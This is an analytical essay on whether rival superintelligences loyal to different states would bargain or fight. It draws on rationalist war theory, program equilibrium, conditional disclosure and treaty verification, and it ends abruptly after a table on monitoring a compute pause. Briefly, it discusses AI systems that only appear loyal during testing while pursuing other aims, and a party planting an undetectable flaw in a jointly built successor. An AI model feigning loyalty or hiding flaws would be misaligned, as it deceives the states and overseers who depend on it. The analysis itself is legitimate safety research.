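# Conflict and bargaining between rival superintelligences loyal to different states

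## The question, and why rational rivals ever fight

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and research. No public evidence shows that any state has one. Suppose two rival states each acquire one that serves only that state, and the states dispute something both want, such as a stretch of seabed. They could reach a settlement on who gets how much. The side that wants a change could be deterred, leaving things as they are because an attack would do it more harm than good. Or they could go to war. The question is which outcome to expect, and how much depends on each system serving only one state.

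An AI system's principal is the person or body it acts for. National loyalty is a system's disposition to advance one state's interests over those of others, where "the state" could mean the leader, the government as an institution, or the population. These can want different things from a war. For example, a leader who needs a victory to stay in office may accept losses that the people who would suffer them would refuse.

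It is also easy to mistake a system that only seems loyal for one that is. Developers judge a system by its behaviour, much of it in tests, and a system with other aims could behave just as a loyal one would for as long as that suited those aims. A state that sent such a system to negotiate would think it had sent an agent, when it had added another party to the dispute. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the standard theory of war to that kind of dispute, between AI systems and humanity as a whole. Two systems that only seemed loyal might strike a bargain that harmed both states, or fight over goals that neither state has. The theory below also covers these cases, since it applies to whichever parties make the choices, but the relevant gains and losses are then the systems' own.

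Governments and defence analysts have begun to treat a version of this question as a practical one. In late September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Despite the name, the talks are about AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government's text has "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both versions. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump put under his director of national intelligence in October is presumably also about AI in general (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*,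 2026).

The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, and they had a recent reason to want one. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The incident did not involve a superintelligence, and the people responsible were trying to serve their country.

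Analysts have started to study the harder case, though much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Root (2026), at the research organisation RAND, uses game theory to model the American and Chinese race toward AGI in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines four phases of the competition, ending with one in which both states have AGI. It identifies several ways the race could make military conflict more likely, but it also warns that AGI would not bring dominance by itself, because a state would still have to find effective and worthwhile uses for it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,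 consider the risk of war alongside the risks of being overtaken and of losing control of the technology. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, expects superintelligence to transform geopolitics if it arrives, but adds that its arrival is not certain.

### The bargaining range

The theory starts from a puzzle about ordinary wars. The two sides could have agreed beforehand on whatever division they end up with after fighting, and kept what the war destroyed. The puzzle is why they failed to find a deal that was better for both than fighting, even if each hoped to gain more from war than it would lose. Political scientists, and now people who write about AI, mostly use the form Fearon gave this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

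Suppose the disputed good is worth 1, and a deal gives side A a share x and side B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. Whatever the outcome, fighting also causes losses worth cA to A and cB to B, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, war is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting. B prefers a deal whenever 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which means x is below p + cB. Any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better than war for both sides. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total losses from fighting, so the range exists whenever fighting causes any losses.

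If p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.2, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.2 to B. The total is only 0.7 because fighting would waste the other 0.3. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.8 of the seabed leaves both sides better off than war would.

Whether peace requires a settlement or only deterrence depends on how much A already holds. If A holds 0.6, neither side can gain by attacking, and deterrence preserves the status quo. If A holds only 0.4, it would rather fight than accept that share, and B can keep the peace only by conceding at least 0.1. How much more A gets depends on how they bargain. If A can take what it wants and leave B to accept the loss or fight, A takes 0.8. If B makes the only offer, A gets 0.5. The two sides are bargaining over the 0.3 between these outcomes, and both know they would lose it by fighting.

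A deal in the range need not be fair. If p is 0.98, cA is 0.01 and cB is 0.02, the range runs from 0.97 to 1, so peace means that B gives up nearly everything. A state would be in A's position if its system gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Goldstein thinks such models have no use when one party is vastly stronger, as when people step on ant-hills. The model is most useful for two systems of roughly comparable strength.

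Fearon needed three assumptions. The sides know that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ. They do not like gambling for its own sake, so they value half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And they can divide the prize as finely as they like. He also treats each state as a single actor, and sets aside wars that leaders start because soldiers and citizens will bear the cost. This last simplification matters for AI systems because whose losses count in cA depends on whether a system is loyal to a leader or to a population. The costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a side that cares more about the seabed has a smaller cA, and the bargaining range narrows even if neither side builds more weapons.

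Given all this, an explanation of war between rational rivals has to show why they fail to reach a deal that exists.

### Secrets, and reasons to keep them

One old answer is that both sides expect to win. Suppose that in the example A puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A will accept no less than 0.8 and B will concede no more than 0.6, so no deal is acceptable to both. In general, the bargaining range disappears when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than cA + cB, which is 0.3 here.

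Fearon accepts the arithmetic and asks how rational leaders could disagree so much. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he holds that two fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. When analysts read the same facts differently because the world is complicated, they do so because their reasoning is limited, a problem superintelligences might have less often. The other source of disagreement is private information, since each side knows things about its own forces, plans or resolve that the other does not. But private information can't be the whole explanation, because both sides would gain from pooling what they know and finding a deal, so something must also stop them from sharing it.

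The motive to bluff stops them. Suppose B is either weak or strong, and A thinks the two equally likely. A would win a war with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong B. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A weak B gets 0.1 from fighting (its 0.2 chance of winning, less the 0.1 loss), so it will let A have up to 0.9. A strong B gets 0.5 from fighting, so it will let A have no more than 0.5. A makes one demand, which B accepts or answers with war.

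| A's demand | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | War, A gets 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.5 | 0.5 |

The larger demand gives A a better result on average, but it carries an even chance of war. A knows the odds and is not making a mistake. It would make the same demand as long as it thought the chance of facing a strong B was below two in three. Yet if B turns out to be strong, both sides would have done better with any division giving A between 0.3 and 0.5 than they do by fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off, in which a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it.

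A learns nothing if B simply says that it is strong, because a weak B would say so too. If A believed the claim, a weak B would keep 0.5 instead of 0.1. Fearon proves a general version of this for his own model, in which A is uncertain about B's costs of war. As long as B loses nothing by talking and A does not choose among its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change. To convince A, a strong B has to do something that a weak B would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops. Such actions often work because they carry a real danger of war, so a strong side may accept that danger in order to be believed.

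Fearon's main historical case is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region than Russia had on Japan's, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. It repeatedly offered compromises, which Russia refused, believing itself stronger. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. In July 1914 Russia had a similar difficulty in conveying its resolve. It told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Berlin had expected bluster from St Petersburg and largely discounted the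 warning.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think the same problem could arise between states with advanced AI. Inspectors can count missiles but not AI capability, and current methods of measuring that capability are imprecise. A side may also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has already compromised its systems. The 1904 problem would be acute here, because a weakness in the other side's software is most useful while that side does not know about it.

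If Powell is right, eliminating secrets would prevent less war than the example suggests. In the standard models, a side with full information always prefers to make whatever concessions would satisfy a dissatisfied rival, because it keeps everything that fighting would have destroyed. Powell thinks this gives a strange reading of the 1930s. Britain began in real doubt about what Hitler wanted, and made concessions to find out. Germany's occupation of what was left of Czechoslovakia reduced that doubt but brought war closer, because Britain was now fairly sure that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Long wars are also hard to explain by a lack of information. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Even if two AI systems could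 read each other perfectly, one might still prefer fighting the other to satisfying it.

### Promises that will not hold

Powell's own explanation is that states often cannot make credible commitments. A commitment is a promise or threat, and it is credible if others have reason to believe it because whoever made it can no longer gain by breaking it or is unable to break it. No court or police force makes promises between states credible. Two states can therefore agree on each side's odds of winning a war, know exactly what the other wants, and see a deal that both prefer to fighting, but still fail to reach it because one would have reason to break it later and the other knows this.

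The Winter War of 1939 may be an example of a commitment problem. Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Neither side valued the islands nearly enough to justify a war over them alone. But the Finns believed that Stalin would use the improved position to press for more, and he could not convincingly promise otherwise. Fearon tentatively suggests that this contributed to a war that both sides clearly wished to avoid. He finds the same problem where one side is growing stronger and where striking first brings a large advantage. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks that commitment problems make up the larger part of the danger before one state reaches superintelligence.

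Rivals might also fight because a prize, such as a throne, is hard to divide. Fearon accepts this possibility but doubts that it explains much, since states can usually add money or concessions on other issues, and can in principle take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lottery. Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war.

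The first example shows why. Suppose the whole seabed must go to one side, with p = 0.6 and war costs of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, as before. A lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance of getting the seabed is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 and 0.2, so both sides should prefer the lottery. But the loser of the draw gets nothing, and war is still worth 0.5 to A or 0.2 to B, so whichever side loses will fight. Both sides prefer the lottery to war beforehand, but there is no way to make the loser accept the result.

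### Missed agreements and a taste for conflict

Rational parties may fail to find a good outcome even when one is available and stable, though both of Fearon's main causes rest on the assumption that they will find it. Suppose that in the first example A resolves to accept nothing less than 0.75 and B resolves to concede nothing more than 0.55. Each demand lies inside the range and is sensible if the other side gives way, but together they produce a war. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve, has this form. Theorists call this failure miscoordination. It requires only uncertainty about what the other side will do, and can happen without any secret about strength or costs or any broken promise. Binding promises can make it worse if each side has committed itself to a demand that the other cannot accept.

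Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. His view is most persuasive when both sides want the same outcome and only need to say so, and less persuasive in the seabed dispute, where A's favourite peaceful outcome is 0.8 and B's is 0.5.

The last cause is the parties' own preferences. A side that likes risk may prefer an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. A spiteful side counts its rival's losses as gains, which offset some of its own losses from war. A side that would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than its first demand acts as if it had committed itself to that demand, though it never chose to. Such preferences narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, so the other causes do more harm, and in extreme cases no such deal exists. Whether loyalty to one nation would bring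 these preferences with it is a separate and partly empirical question.

### How complete the list is

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask what could lead very capable AI systems into a war that all of them would regret, meaning that there was another possible outcome they all preferred. They consider agents that maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. They conclude that, apart from a few implausible edge cases, such agents would fight a war of this kind only because of private information that they cannot or will not disclose, inability to commit to peace, or miscoordination. They separately treat conflict that at least one side does not regard as costly.

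They argue informally, by elimination. They start with games in which nothing is secret and the players are in equilibrium, so each knows the other's strategy and makes the best reply to it. Kalai and others showed in 2010 that players in such games can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, if they have two abilities. They must be able to make commitments that depend on what the other side has verifiably committed to, and to tie both sides' choices to a shared random draw. So if every equilibrium of such a game is wasteful, either the players cannot make such commitments, or the prize is indivisible and they cannot randomise.

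If the players have secrets, the gamble in the table above can be rational, but only as long as they cannot disclose them or would not benefit from doing so. This completes the list of games in which every equilibrium is wasteful. In other games, a good equilibrium exists but the players settle on a bad one. For example, two hunters may each chase a hare because each expects the other to, although both would rather catch a stag together. Clifton and colleagues think capable agents are unlikely to settle on a bad equilibrium but cannot rule it out.

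Rational players may also be out of equilibrium, because rationality alone does not let a player predict what the other will do. In that case, either both are aiming at some efficient outcome and miss, which is miscoordination, or at least one has picked a strategy that makes every efficient outcome impossible. A player that can make conditional commitments would pick such a strategy only if it feared an opponent who punishes conditional cooperators and spares the unconditionally hostile, an edge case that seems implausible.

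In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton call the result the first exhaustive taxonomy of the causes of rational conflict. The elimination looks sound on its own terms, though the treatment of indivisible stakes is untidy. The appendix of the 2022 essay lists them as a source of wasteful conflict when no lottery is possible, but a footnote says that a war over them is not wasteful. Whether such a war is wasteful depends on whether one counts a lottery that nobody can hold as a possible outcome.

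The list's more serious limits are its omissions. It covers only agents who make no errors, so the false report about the Chinese ship fits none of its headings, because the danger there came from a mistake that people believed. The list also does not distinguish a wasteful trade dispute from a catastrophe, since both count as inefficient, and it does not give the chance of war in any particular case. States nearly always have secrets and lack a court to enforce their promises, yet most of the time they are at peace. Fearon conceded as much. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, went further, concluding that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a given crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

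### Kinds of evidence

No pair of rival superintelligences exists to observe, so all the evidence on how they would behave is indirect. Formal theory of the kind above can be extended furthest beyond present technology, because it does not depend on who the parties are or how intelligent they are. It establishes what follows from its assumptions, but no proof can show whether a real system, trained by methods its makers only partly understand, would satisfy them.

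The record of states has the opposite strengths, since both the stakes and the wars were real. But great-power crises are few, and historians dispute the causes of most of them. In every one, the decision-makers were people who reasoned at human speed, could not let an opponent inspect their thinking, and feared for their own lives. Scenarios, war games and surveys do include advanced AI, but the AI does what the scenario's author or the human player supposes it would do, and no participant suffers the consequences of losing a war.

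Researchers can also test AI models by casting them as leaders of rival states or by having them bargain and make binding agreements. Only these experiments provide direct evidence of how machines act in a crisis or a negotiation. However, the models fall well short of superintelligence, their behaviour can change with the wording of the instructions, and a model that treats a simulated crisis as a game may act differently in a real one. The bargaining experiments mostly use small games in which everyone can see the payoffs, which removes much of what makes real disputes hard. Finally, researchers can measure whose side present models take by asking them about disputed territory, for instance, or rival governments. This bears most directly on national loyalty, but a model's answers may favour one side only because of the text it learned from, and they are weak evidence of what the same model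 would do if it controlled a state's weapons.

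## Theory: how superintelligences could settle what diplomats cannot

A diplomat can promise that her government will not ask for more next year, but she cannot prove that it means this or stop a later government from changing course. Much of Fearon's account of war rests on these two limits. A computer system might escape both, because others can in principle read its code, and the code can keep running after its makers change their minds. The strongest case for peace between rival superintelligences relies on these two properties and does not require the systems to be kinder than people or to care about each other's states.

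### Programs that read each other

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to deploy a new weapon or hold it back. They choose only once, and at the same time. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A deploys | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A and B each get 1 more by deploying than by holding back, whatever the other does. So both deploy and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both held back.

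In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program can read the other's text before it picks an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own program. Suppose both states submit the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise deploy". The texts match, so both hold back and get 2. If A submits anything else, B's program finds a mismatch and deploys, which leaves A with 1 at most. A has no reason to switch, and neither does B. Neither state has to trust the other's intentions, because each program can read both the promise to hold back and the threat to deploy in the other's text.

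*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the trick in work that predates Tennenholtz's paper, by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The trick is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the programs will defect against each other if one of them contains an extra comment, even though the comment doesn't affect what the program does. Rival states whose engineers work separately and in secret would be unlikely to submit identical code.

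*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this problem with programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour. They can cooperate with programs written quite differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a simple program of this type, which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

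Two copies of this program will cooperate, even though each one's proof that the other will cooperate seems to depend on the other finding such a proof too. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both copies cooperate. If it is provable, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, so it is true. The theorem therefore implies that the claim is provable, and so the copies cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues credit Critch and others with showing in 2022 that this works for programs with limited computing power, as long as they can search through long enough proofs.

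*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) asks how much conditional commitments can achieve in general. Such commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each commitment respond only to the text of the other, not to the action it produces. Their theorem, which Clifton and colleagues relied on, covers any two-player game with finitely many actions. It shows that some set of possible commitments has equilibria that produce every achievable pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the other did its worst. In the weapons game that minimum is 1, so mutual restraint, which gives each player 2, can be an equilibrium outcome. Either player may also decline to commit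 and play the original game.

The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, such as both states submitting a program that always deploys. The states could also bind themselves to incompatible demands. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether commitments like those in their proof are possible in practice.

Real rivals would also see only part of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. The model reduces to Tennenholtz's setting when the probabilities single out the right program, and to the original game when they carry no information. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. More cooperation also emerged when successful programs could displace unsuccessful ones. So a partial view of a rival's program may still be useful.

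### Proving strength without giving away secrets

In all of these games, both sides know the payoffs. A state that is secretly strong can't convince its rival just by saying so, because a weak state would say the same. Letting inspectors in might seem to solve this. Economists have found that when players can prove what they know, they often reveal everything, because others take silence as a sign of weakness.

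*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which this fails. A country could let its rival's inspectors confirm the strength of its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without an inspection, the rival will not risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. The strong B in the earlier seabed example is in this position. If B proved its strength, A would offer it 0.5, which is no better than war. A could then also attack the weak point, so B does better to keep its secret and fight.

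DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Each side binds itself to reveal its secrets only to a counterpart that has bound itself to do the same and to carry out the agreed deal, which here includes leaving the weak point alone. If a side submits any other commitment, its rival reveals nothing and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the payoffs available in equilibrium are then exactly the achievable ones that meet a condition like the one in Kalai's theorem. Whatever its own secret, each side must expect at least what it could secure if its rival did its worst and revealed nothing. An outcome is efficient if no side could do better without another doing worse, and every efficient outcome that meets this condition is available. Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who cannot prove their secrets, but it covers only deals in which nobody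 would gain by lying, and in some bargaining problems no such deal is efficient.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Both sides start from the same probabilities for each other's possible secrets, and neither can fake a disclosure. Each can verify that the other's commitment is binding, and both observe a random signal that neither can rig. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no human institution or AI system of the time had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. They presented the theorem as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party.

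DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how programs that are not identical could make such commitments, building on a program that Oesterheld published in 2019. Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 1 in 100, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, for about 100 levels on average. Eventually one simulated program cooperates unconditionally, and the program at each level above copies it. The small chance of unconditional cooperation leaves the programs slightly open to exploitation. If that chance is 1 in 100, a cheater could gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game against DiGiovanni and Clifton's version. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) adds that their programs need a shared source of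 randomness, and that each must report the probabilities with which it will act in a form the others can read directly.

If a system lets its rival read its whole program, the rival may learn its secrets before they reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or having each system place a copy of itself in a sealed box. The copies can inspect each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. They report back only what each system should do and whatever facts the commitments allow them to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's commitment withholds, the box deletes its contents. Diplomats cannot offer this safeguard, because they remember the secrets they have seen. Both states would have to trust the box's hardware, although the box makes no decisions about the dispute.

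### A jointly built successor or enforcer

Rivals that cannot read each other's existing systems could build a new one together. Optimists in earlier forum debates about AI argued that two superintelligences with opposed goals would have no reason to fight. The two would agree on who would probably win, create a successor whose goals combined theirs in a suitable proportion, and keep what the war would have destroyed. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites posts by Dai from 2009 and 2019 for the idea of merging goals. If UA and UB measure how well an outcome serves sides A and B, the successor would choose whatever maximises wUA + (1 − w)UB. The two measures need no common unit, because the parties bargain over the weight w.

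Sceptics in those debates replied that a system could send its rival fake source code, and that a more intelligent system would make better fakes. Optimists answered that neither side would have to believe anything about the other's code if they built the successor from scratch while both watched, then handed their resources over to it. A side with a hidden military advantage could ask for a larger share on condition that the successor confirmed the advantage. One sceptic pointed out that even mentioning a hidden advantage reveals information. Another thought the sides would have to create the merged system before bargaining, because only that system could safely check their claims.

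A less drastic arrangement keeps both systems and adds an enforcer, a third system that both sides trust and that can punish whoever breaks the agreement. The enforcer can deter breaches without catching all of them. If B could gain 0.2 by breaking a deal and the enforcer detects half of all breaches, B will comply as long as the penalty exceeds 0.4. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would prevent invasions, genocides and similar catastrophes and leave small crimes to national governments. The powers that built it might give it the forces it needed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to the settlement of space, where settlers might otherwise have no government above them.

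States might more readily accept an arbitrator without weapons, which would only judge whether each party meant to keep its word. *Commitment and credibility* considers one that several systems build together, so that none can secretly bias it. It would have to be much more capable than the systems it judged. Even that might not be enough, since researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still understand little of how they produce its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to become more capable as the systems did, and they would keep paying for it only while the deals it made possible were worth more than it cost.

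### Lotteries for prizes that cannot be split

Between states, a lottery for an indivisible prize fails because the loser of the draw will fight. Binding programs would remove that obstacle.

Kalai and colleagues use a game in which each of two players can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. When the players randomise separately, as in Tennenholtz's version, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so on equal terms they can average at most about 3.1 each. If a single fair draw decides who relinquishes, they average 5 each. They can hold the draw without a referee by each secretly submitting a number and letting the sum decide the winner, so neither can fix the result alone. Both players commit to their programs before the draw, so the loser's program relinquishes even though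 its owner would now rather fight and get 2.

A lottery need not have even odds. If the seabed is indivisible and the earlier values hold, both sides prefer a lottery to war as long as A's chance of winning it is between 0.5 and 0.8. Powell finds that when fighting is destructive, a deal is possible even between sides that like risk, because a lottery can offer them the same gamble as the war without the damage.

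The parties still need to agree on the odds. Participants in the forum debates suggested a simulated war, or a real one confined to a hundredth of the disputed resources, with both sides bound in advance to accept the result. An accurate simulation would need true data about both sides' forces, so each side would need a safe way to disclose its data.

### From small deals to a permanent settlement

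*Freeing Thucydides*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses several of these mechanisms to argue that AI could permanently end military rivalry between great powers. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake a dominant one. The post credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and describes itself as speculative.

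States that could agree to do without armies would have more to spend on everything else, but a state that disarms is at the mercy of its neighbours, whatever they have promised. People within a state mostly solve a similar problem. They sign contracts with strangers because they know the state will punish anyone who breaks a contract. Groups of states have sometimes set up an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they federated. But rival powers have never had a global institution they could trust with enough force to bind them all. Such an institution would have to detect and punish violations, and safely receive and check each side's secrets. According to the post, an AI system in control of weapons could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

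For this to work, the AI systems must be able to construct such a deal, and humans must trust them. The post discusses several ways the first condition could fail. A state might forbid its systems to bargain, but its leaders could then negotiate directly or use other systems, unless the state had already used the same commitment technology to rule out deals. Opposed goals are mostly not an obstacle, because the parties can hold a weighted lottery. The exception is a system that values its rival's losses for their own sake, a case the author considers contrived. Verification is a more serious problem, though the author guesses, without confidence, that sufficiently powerful systems would solve it.

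The post treats human trust as less of an obstacle. By the time such a deal is possible, leaders will depend on AI to run much of the economy and the armed forces. The systems they already trust with those tasks would negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than the alternative. Trust would not have to be complete, because a leader who expects to be hopelessly outgunned within months might accept a considerable risk that the enforcer turns out badly.

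This argument gives more reason to think leaders would agree than to think they should. Leaders who relied on their systems for everything else would find it hard to notice if one of those systems only seemed loyal.

The last step is to make the settlement permanent. States could begin with small agreements instead of a single treaty that settles everything, and the author expects these to grow into comprehensive ones, possibly very fast by human standards. The author argues that if an agreement acceptable to everyone exists, each party would rather rule out military force forever than leave the outcome open to a future challenge. This seems the weakest part of the argument. A side that expects to be much stronger in ten years has a reason to keep the question open, unless the permanent deal already compensates it for that future strength, and the two sides may disagree about how much that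 strength is worth. The author also warns that a permanent settlement could be bad. It would serve whoever held power when the parties agreed to it, and systems loyal to political leaders might help those leaders take everything from everyone else.

### How much verification is enough

Everything so far assumes that one side can find out what the other's system will do. Training produces a modern AI system's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but inspecting them does not by itself reveal how the system will behave. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that separately trained systems could be worse at understanding each other than humans are, since humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a side which shows its code must also prove that this code controls its behaviour. They doubt that independently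 trained systems could read each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated.

Superintelligences might be able to verify each other in ways that human inspectors cannot. They could redesign themselves to be easier to interpret, and might choose to if transparency brought them better deals. Two rivals could also keep their weights in joint custody, so that neither could change its own without the other knowing. But a system could hide something in the outside world before it became transparent, and even a thorough inspection of its weights afterwards might not reveal it.

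If rivals build a successor together, one side might plant a flaw during training that the other could not detect, particularly if the first side was more skilled in that area. Any tool used to look for flaws would itself need checking, and so would the tool that checked it. *Freeing Thucydides* responds that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative.

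How reliable verification must be depends on how destructive war would be. In the seabed example, war is worth 0.5 to A. Suppose a deal offers A 0.65, but sabotage would leave it with nothing. A still prefers the deal if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below about 23 per cent. A dominant side for which war is worth 0.97 and the deal 0.985 would tolerate a chance of only about 1.5 per cent. Imperfect verification may therefore be enough when both sides expect war to be ruinous, but it is much less likely to be enough when one side expects to win with few losses.

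Checking may also take too much computing power. A system that predicts its rival by simulating it has to do roughly as much computing as the rival does, and nested simulations multiply the computing required. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) studies a version of program equilibrium in which payoffs shrink the longer the programs compute. Similarly, a proof that the other side will comply may exist but be too long to find. The parties could reduce the work by verifying only a simple mechanism that carries out the treaty. *Commitment and credibility* gives the example of nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could trigger, which the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War. Such mechanisms are easy to understand from outside, but they suit simple threats better than complicated treaties.

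A further objection concerns timing. *Commitment and credibility* argues that early AI systems could be superhuman in most respects but still poor at making commitments, and that strong commitments might be possible only for successors deliberately made transparent. For a time, two states could then have systems able to fight a devastating war but unable to bind themselves to keep the peace. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that faster change makes commitment harder, but predicts that the higher stakes will push states to negotiate. A commenter on the post objects that higher stakes could also make the fear of losing intolerable, so that "the situation ends in fire", and asks whether AI would improve coordination faster than it raised the risk of someone taking everything. The post does not compare the two rates.

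### How growing compute erodes an agreement

An agreement may also stop working over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their most advanced AI and check on each other. The systems in the model are not superintelligent, but a treaty between superintelligences could have the same problem if the power to break it kept growing.

The leading country starts six months ahead. About four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. The follower has fewer of these ideas to draw on as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If both countries paused and the follower secretly resumed work, the leader would have those 12 months to find out and restart. But both keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. A secret programme that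 starts later therefore runs faster and leaves the leader less time to respond, even though the visible gap has not changed.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race openly. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other catches it in time. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which falls to 2.5 when q is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of detection is therefore enough to make cheating worse than complying on average, although a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three.

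Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. The chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 0.32 when mw is about 0.383. A shorter time to respond therefore requires a higher m for the same chance of discovery. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and each gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above about 0.056.

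| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up in secret | Monitoring rate (m) needed | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

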